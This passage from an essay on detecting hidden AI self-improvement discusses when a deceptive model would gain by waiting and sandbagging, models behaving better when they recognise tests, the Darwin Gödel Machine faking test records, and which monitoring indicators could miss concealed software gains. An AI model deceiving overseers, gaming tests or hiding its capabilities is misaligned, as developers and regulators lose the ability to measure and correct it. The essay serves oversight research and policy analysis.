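A deceptive system must also gain enough by waiting to justify the risk. Suppose that each month brings a 20% chance that retraining changes the system's goals or that somebody discovers the deception. The chance that it keeps its goals and stays undetected for a year is then 0.8¹², or about 7%. Waiting that long is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 14 times what the system could get immediately. Frequent retraining and inspection therefore make waiting a poor choice, at least if the system can't influence the retraining.

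AlphaZero meets none of these conditions, because it has no representation of developers, tests or its own future. A coding agent built on a language model might meet some of them, because the model has learned from a lot of text about how companies test AI.

Anthropic and METR have disagreed about whether a model would have a reason to hide its abilities. Anthropic argued in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 would gain little from doing so, because a model that seems unreliable is used less and given fewer permissions, which leaves it fewer chances to do harm. METR replied in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that a misaligned model might still benefit from misleading researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a more powerful successor or a better opportunity. This argument is close to Bostrom's. METR classed the disagreement as minor, however,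 and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low. It also questioned Anthropic's claim that training for reliability would make deliberate failure difficult. If that training used mostly short tasks, a model might still be able to fail long ones on purpose.

### Models that recognise tests

The condition with the most evidence is that the model can tell when it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document published with the model in September 2025, reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became somewhat more common.

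In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) thought that the model's recognition of tests might have weakened the results of the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such recognition may be more common than the company believes.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the developers will measure a rate of 1%, a tenth of the true figure. As the model gets better at recognising tests, it will look safer even if its behaviour in real use stays the same.

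Recognising a test doesn't show that a model is concealing anything. Many tests are contrived, with a conveniently placed secret or an implausible emergency, and a model that remarks on this may just be reading carefully. Recognition also need not change how the model behaves. The suppression experiment is more worrying because it suggests that recognition was improving the model's behaviour, though it doesn't show that the model had a plan. Most of this evidence also concerns tests of behaviour, and behaving better when it recognises a test is different from a model scoring worse on purpose.

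Counting the suspicions a model writes down will also become less useful if models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident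 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also judged Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers' reasoning is less reassuring if self-improvement continues, because a safety case that depends on a model's limits gets weaker with each improvement.

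### How much the absence of a secret case proves

Sceptics can point out that nobody has shown a model secretly improving itself. The known cases of deception are also rather clumsy. For instance, the Darwin Gödel Machine's faked test records were in an archive that its developers could read. Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. In recent incidents they left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning and activity logs.

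The lack of any known failed attempt is evidence against the idea that today's systems are already improving themselves without their developers noticing. A system would have to improve itself and hide it at the same time, repeatedly and without a mistake, and both are hard. If models often tried this, someone should have caught one failing by now.

But researchers can study only the incidents they discover, which would not include a well-hidden case. Finding no cases is therefore stronger evidence that none exist if the searches were likely to succeed. Suppose someone begins with a 10% suspicion that a company's system is secretly improving itself, and a search finds nothing. If the search had a 90% chance of catching such a system, the suspicion should fall to about 1%. If it had only a 20% chance, the suspicion should fall to about 8%.

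Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. When a company reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has made the model safer or only taught it to do well on those benchmarks. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of hidden activity.

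A model can change in ways that nobody intended even if it isn't secretly plotting. The student models that came to prefer wolves had no reason to hide it, but a test with the wrong system prompt still missed the preference.

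## What would give a hidden improvement away

Developers who can't interpret a model's weights can still monitor what goes into building it and what it produces, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone could hide a large improvement for long. A system usually needs a lot of computing power to become far more capable, and other people want that computing power too. A company that gains a much better system will also normally use it. But some kinds of improvement leave far fewer traces than others.

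### Chips, power and money

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2025, would be hard for a company's staff to miss. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and costs $2 an hour to rent. The run then takes about 69 million chip-hours. To finish it in 90 days, the company needs about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts of power, at a cost of about $140 million. If researchers at the company compete for chips, someone would soon ask what these were being used for.

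Outsiders would find it harder to tell. In a June 2026 essay about a possible pause in AI development, Anthropic wrote that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". During such a pause, companies in several countries would have to check that the others had stopped. Unlike a silo, which has one use, the chips in a data centre can be used to train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. The run in the example would use only 4.5% of the power if a company's data centres draw a gigawatt in total. Anthropic adds that the incentive to cheat would be enormous, because whoever continued while others paused could take the lead.

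That comparison concerns hiding a run from rivals and governments. A company's own staff would know about a run that size, but they could easily overlook a small one. When Anthropic's agents looked for ways to correct faults in small models, each method took about half an hour on one chip. A cluster of 32,000 chips could run about 1.5 million such jobs a day.

### Gains from software alone

An improvement in software may leave no physical trace. Suppose a company's chips run 100 experiments a week, and an AI system finds a way to run each one with half the compute. The company will probably run 200 experiments instead of switching off half its chips, so its electricity bill and chip orders stay the same. An agent that rewrites its scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, changes only text and code files.

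Such gains can build up. In the accelerating loop worked through earlier, where returns to research are 1.2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, software becomes eight times as efficient in about 31 months. Because this requires no extra chips, satellite photographs of the data centre would show no change.

Customers might notice lower prices or faster answers. But a company can also cut prices by accepting lower profits, and customers won't see a software gain if the company uses the saved compute for research. To recognise the gain, someone would have to know how much compute each job used and what it achieved, and only the company has those records.

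### Records inside a company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a goal of having "eyes on everything" in its AI development. The company would log all critical work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, and training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. The policy describes goals of this kind as public aims rather than hard commitments.

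Complete logs help only if someone knows what to look for. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR suggested tracking measures that would give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on different research inputs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They track how quickly uplift minus one doubles. For example, if uplift rose from 1.5 to 2 in six months, uplift minus one would have doubled from 0.5 to 1, and on the same trend uplift would reach 3 six months later. They also use revenue, which outsiders can see more easily.

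| Indicator | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by each job | Unauthorised training, or chips moving from customers to research | A scaffold edit, or a more efficient job that uses the same chips |
| Number of experiments | AI making experiments quicker to set up | Whether the experiments found anything useful |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | A software gain on existing chips | Who found the gain, and any ability the test doesn't cover |
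| Spending on research | Extra chips or staff that explain a speed-up | Gains that cost almost nothing |
| Coding uplift | Engineers getting more done with AI | Bottlenecks elsewhere, and engineers' errors in judging their own speed |
| Revenue | Better models that customers pay for | Models that the company keeps for itself |
| Share of research led by AI | A shrinking human role | Whether research is going any faster |
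| Progress compared with a forecast | A sudden jump that nobody can explain | Gradual acceleration, if staff keep updating the forecast |

Some indicators can improve because people are supervising less carefully. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year. Better work by Claude would produce that trend, but so would people paying less attention. The company could tell which by having engineers closely check a random sample of sessions that nobody interrupted.

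Forecasts can reveal a change before anyone knows its cause. Suppose a team expects each new model to gain 5 points on some index, and its forecasts are usually within a point of the result. If a model gains 10 points, the team will want to know why. But suppose each model's gain is only 10% larger than the previous model's, and the team always predicts a repeat of the latest gain. After seven models, the gain will have nearly doubled to 9.7 points, though no forecast will have missed by more than a point. To see the acceleration, the team has to compare the latest model with a forecast it made years earlier and never updated.

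Outsiders also need to know when a company began using a model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, identifies the day a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees as one of the more useful dates in METR's November assessment of the company. METR could use that date to put a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues describe measurement that is good enough for governance as the field's "most underpopulated niche". They also point out that outsiders can learn what leading companies do only from what those companies publish.

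### Three companies' thresholds

Leading AI companies have tried to decide in advance how much AI-driven acceleration should trigger further precautions. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably has to do with automated research.

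Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration requires the company to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI. That progress must also be double the fastest rate the company sustained over at least three generations of models before AI gave such help. Finally, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and likely that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

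Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, together they give a ninefold increase. At double the rate, they would have to give an 81-fold increase (9²) in a year.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) also have thresholds for automated AI research. The table compares them with Anthropic's policy.

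| Company | Threshold for replacing researchers | Threshold for faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Twice the earlier pace, observed or expected, plausibly due in large part to automation |
| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
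| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | AI has substantially accelerated progress, for example to twice the historical rate |

If AI doubled a company's pace of progress, the company could therefore be past Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds but well short of OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", for a model that helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. OpenAI's speed test would confirm an acceleration rather late, because at five times the old pace, three months of waiting to see whether it lasts would bring 15 months' worth of progress.

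In July, Anthropic changed its threshold so that it would not be met when AI only makes up for a slowdown in human research. Suppose its models used to gain 10 points a year, but the easy discoveries run out and people alone would now manage only 5. If AI brings the total back up to 10, it has doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because such a trend might continue without speeding up. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect the start of an explosion, but someone who watched only the threshold would miss that the company had come to depend on AI for half its progress.

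All three companies judge for themselves whether they have reached their thresholds. Anthropic warns in its policy that by then AI systems may be doing much of the research and analysis behind the risk assessment, and it recommends that developers seriously consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

In May 2026 METR published its review of Anthropic's February report, which had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to fully automate research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated, so the report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

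METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the lowest answer the 16 employees could give on whether the model met the threshold was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 1% would have given the same answer. Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so.

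METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested the same, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. METR's main criticism was that Anthropic had asked only about full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction.

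METR began this review on 6 March. By the time METR published it, Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

Anthropic's next report, published in August, covered the models it had on 15 July. In it, the company disclosed a model that seemed more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident than before that it was below the threshold.

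The private version expressed even more doubt. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

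The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review if the company both concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and removes important information from the public report. Anthropic concluded that the threshold had not been crossed, so it avoided that requirement. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for a review anyway but had not. METR did review the section on automated research as part of its wider assessment of Anthropic.

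METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the risk report covered. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

In a securities filing that same week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's assessment with the wording of the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Days later, on 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

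This was partly a dispute over definition. The policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met in November without conceding that its models had crossed it in July. METR's main estimate of the speed-up was 1.9, with an interval from well below 2 to well above it, so the exact date of crossing also depended on judgement.

The definition doesn't explain why the public learned so late how close the company was. By August, Anthropic's staff had noticed the acceleration and written that it might exceed a factor of 2, but the public report stated more firmly that it did not. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR the private version and letting METR publish its disagreement, but the public didn't learn what the company had thought until November.

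In this case, people inside the company noticed in time, and people outside it found out late. It is much weaker evidence about whether staff would notice a hidden change in a model, because what they noticed was their own company speeding up, and no AI system was trying to conceal that.

### Reporting duties and auditors

Anthropic's policy covers some models that it uses only internally. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, and each report must include any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already reported. At a minimum, this includes any model used for large-scale research without human involvement. If Anthropic decides between reports that an internal model is significantly riskier, it has 30 days from that decision to publish an analysis, however long it has already been using the model.

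The policy also ensures that many employees know about the risks, because at least 200 must see the full report. Until July, the policy required Anthropic to show it to everyone with ordinary clearance. Staff can report violations of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires disclosures that a company can't drop by rewriting a voluntary policy. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries, usually every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their most advanced models. They must also report certain serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased.

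SB 53 therefore covers some models that the public never sees. But it defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A developer would have to report a doubling of the pace of research only if its own assessment linked the doubling to such an outcome. The 15-day limit for reporting an incident doesn't apply until someone discovers the incident.

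The European Union's AI Act depends more on compute. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations of training. Better software lets more capable models stay below this threshold. If efficiency triples in a year, a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train takes about 0.7 × 10²⁵ the next year, with the same abilities. The Act is also aimed mainly at models that companies put on the market, so it may not cover a model that only helps to build its successor.

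Both laws concern models with broad abilities, so they probably wouldn't cover a truly narrow system that improved itself. Most of today's coding agents, though, run on models that have such abilities.

Anthropic made the clearest public statement about its threshold in a securities filing, because it was preparing to sell shares and the law required it to tell investors about material risks. A company that stays private doesn't have to make such a filing.

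Regular outside audits could fill part of the gap. The White House announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. Until those standards appear, it is unclear whether the auditors will have to examine models that a company uses only internally.

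To detect the kind of acceleration that Anthropic reported, an auditor would need access to a company's records on the models it uses internally. The most useful records would be the date each model entered internal use, the compute and staff used to develop it, and its scores on tests that the company could not replace at will. The auditor would also need the right to publish conclusions that the company disputed.
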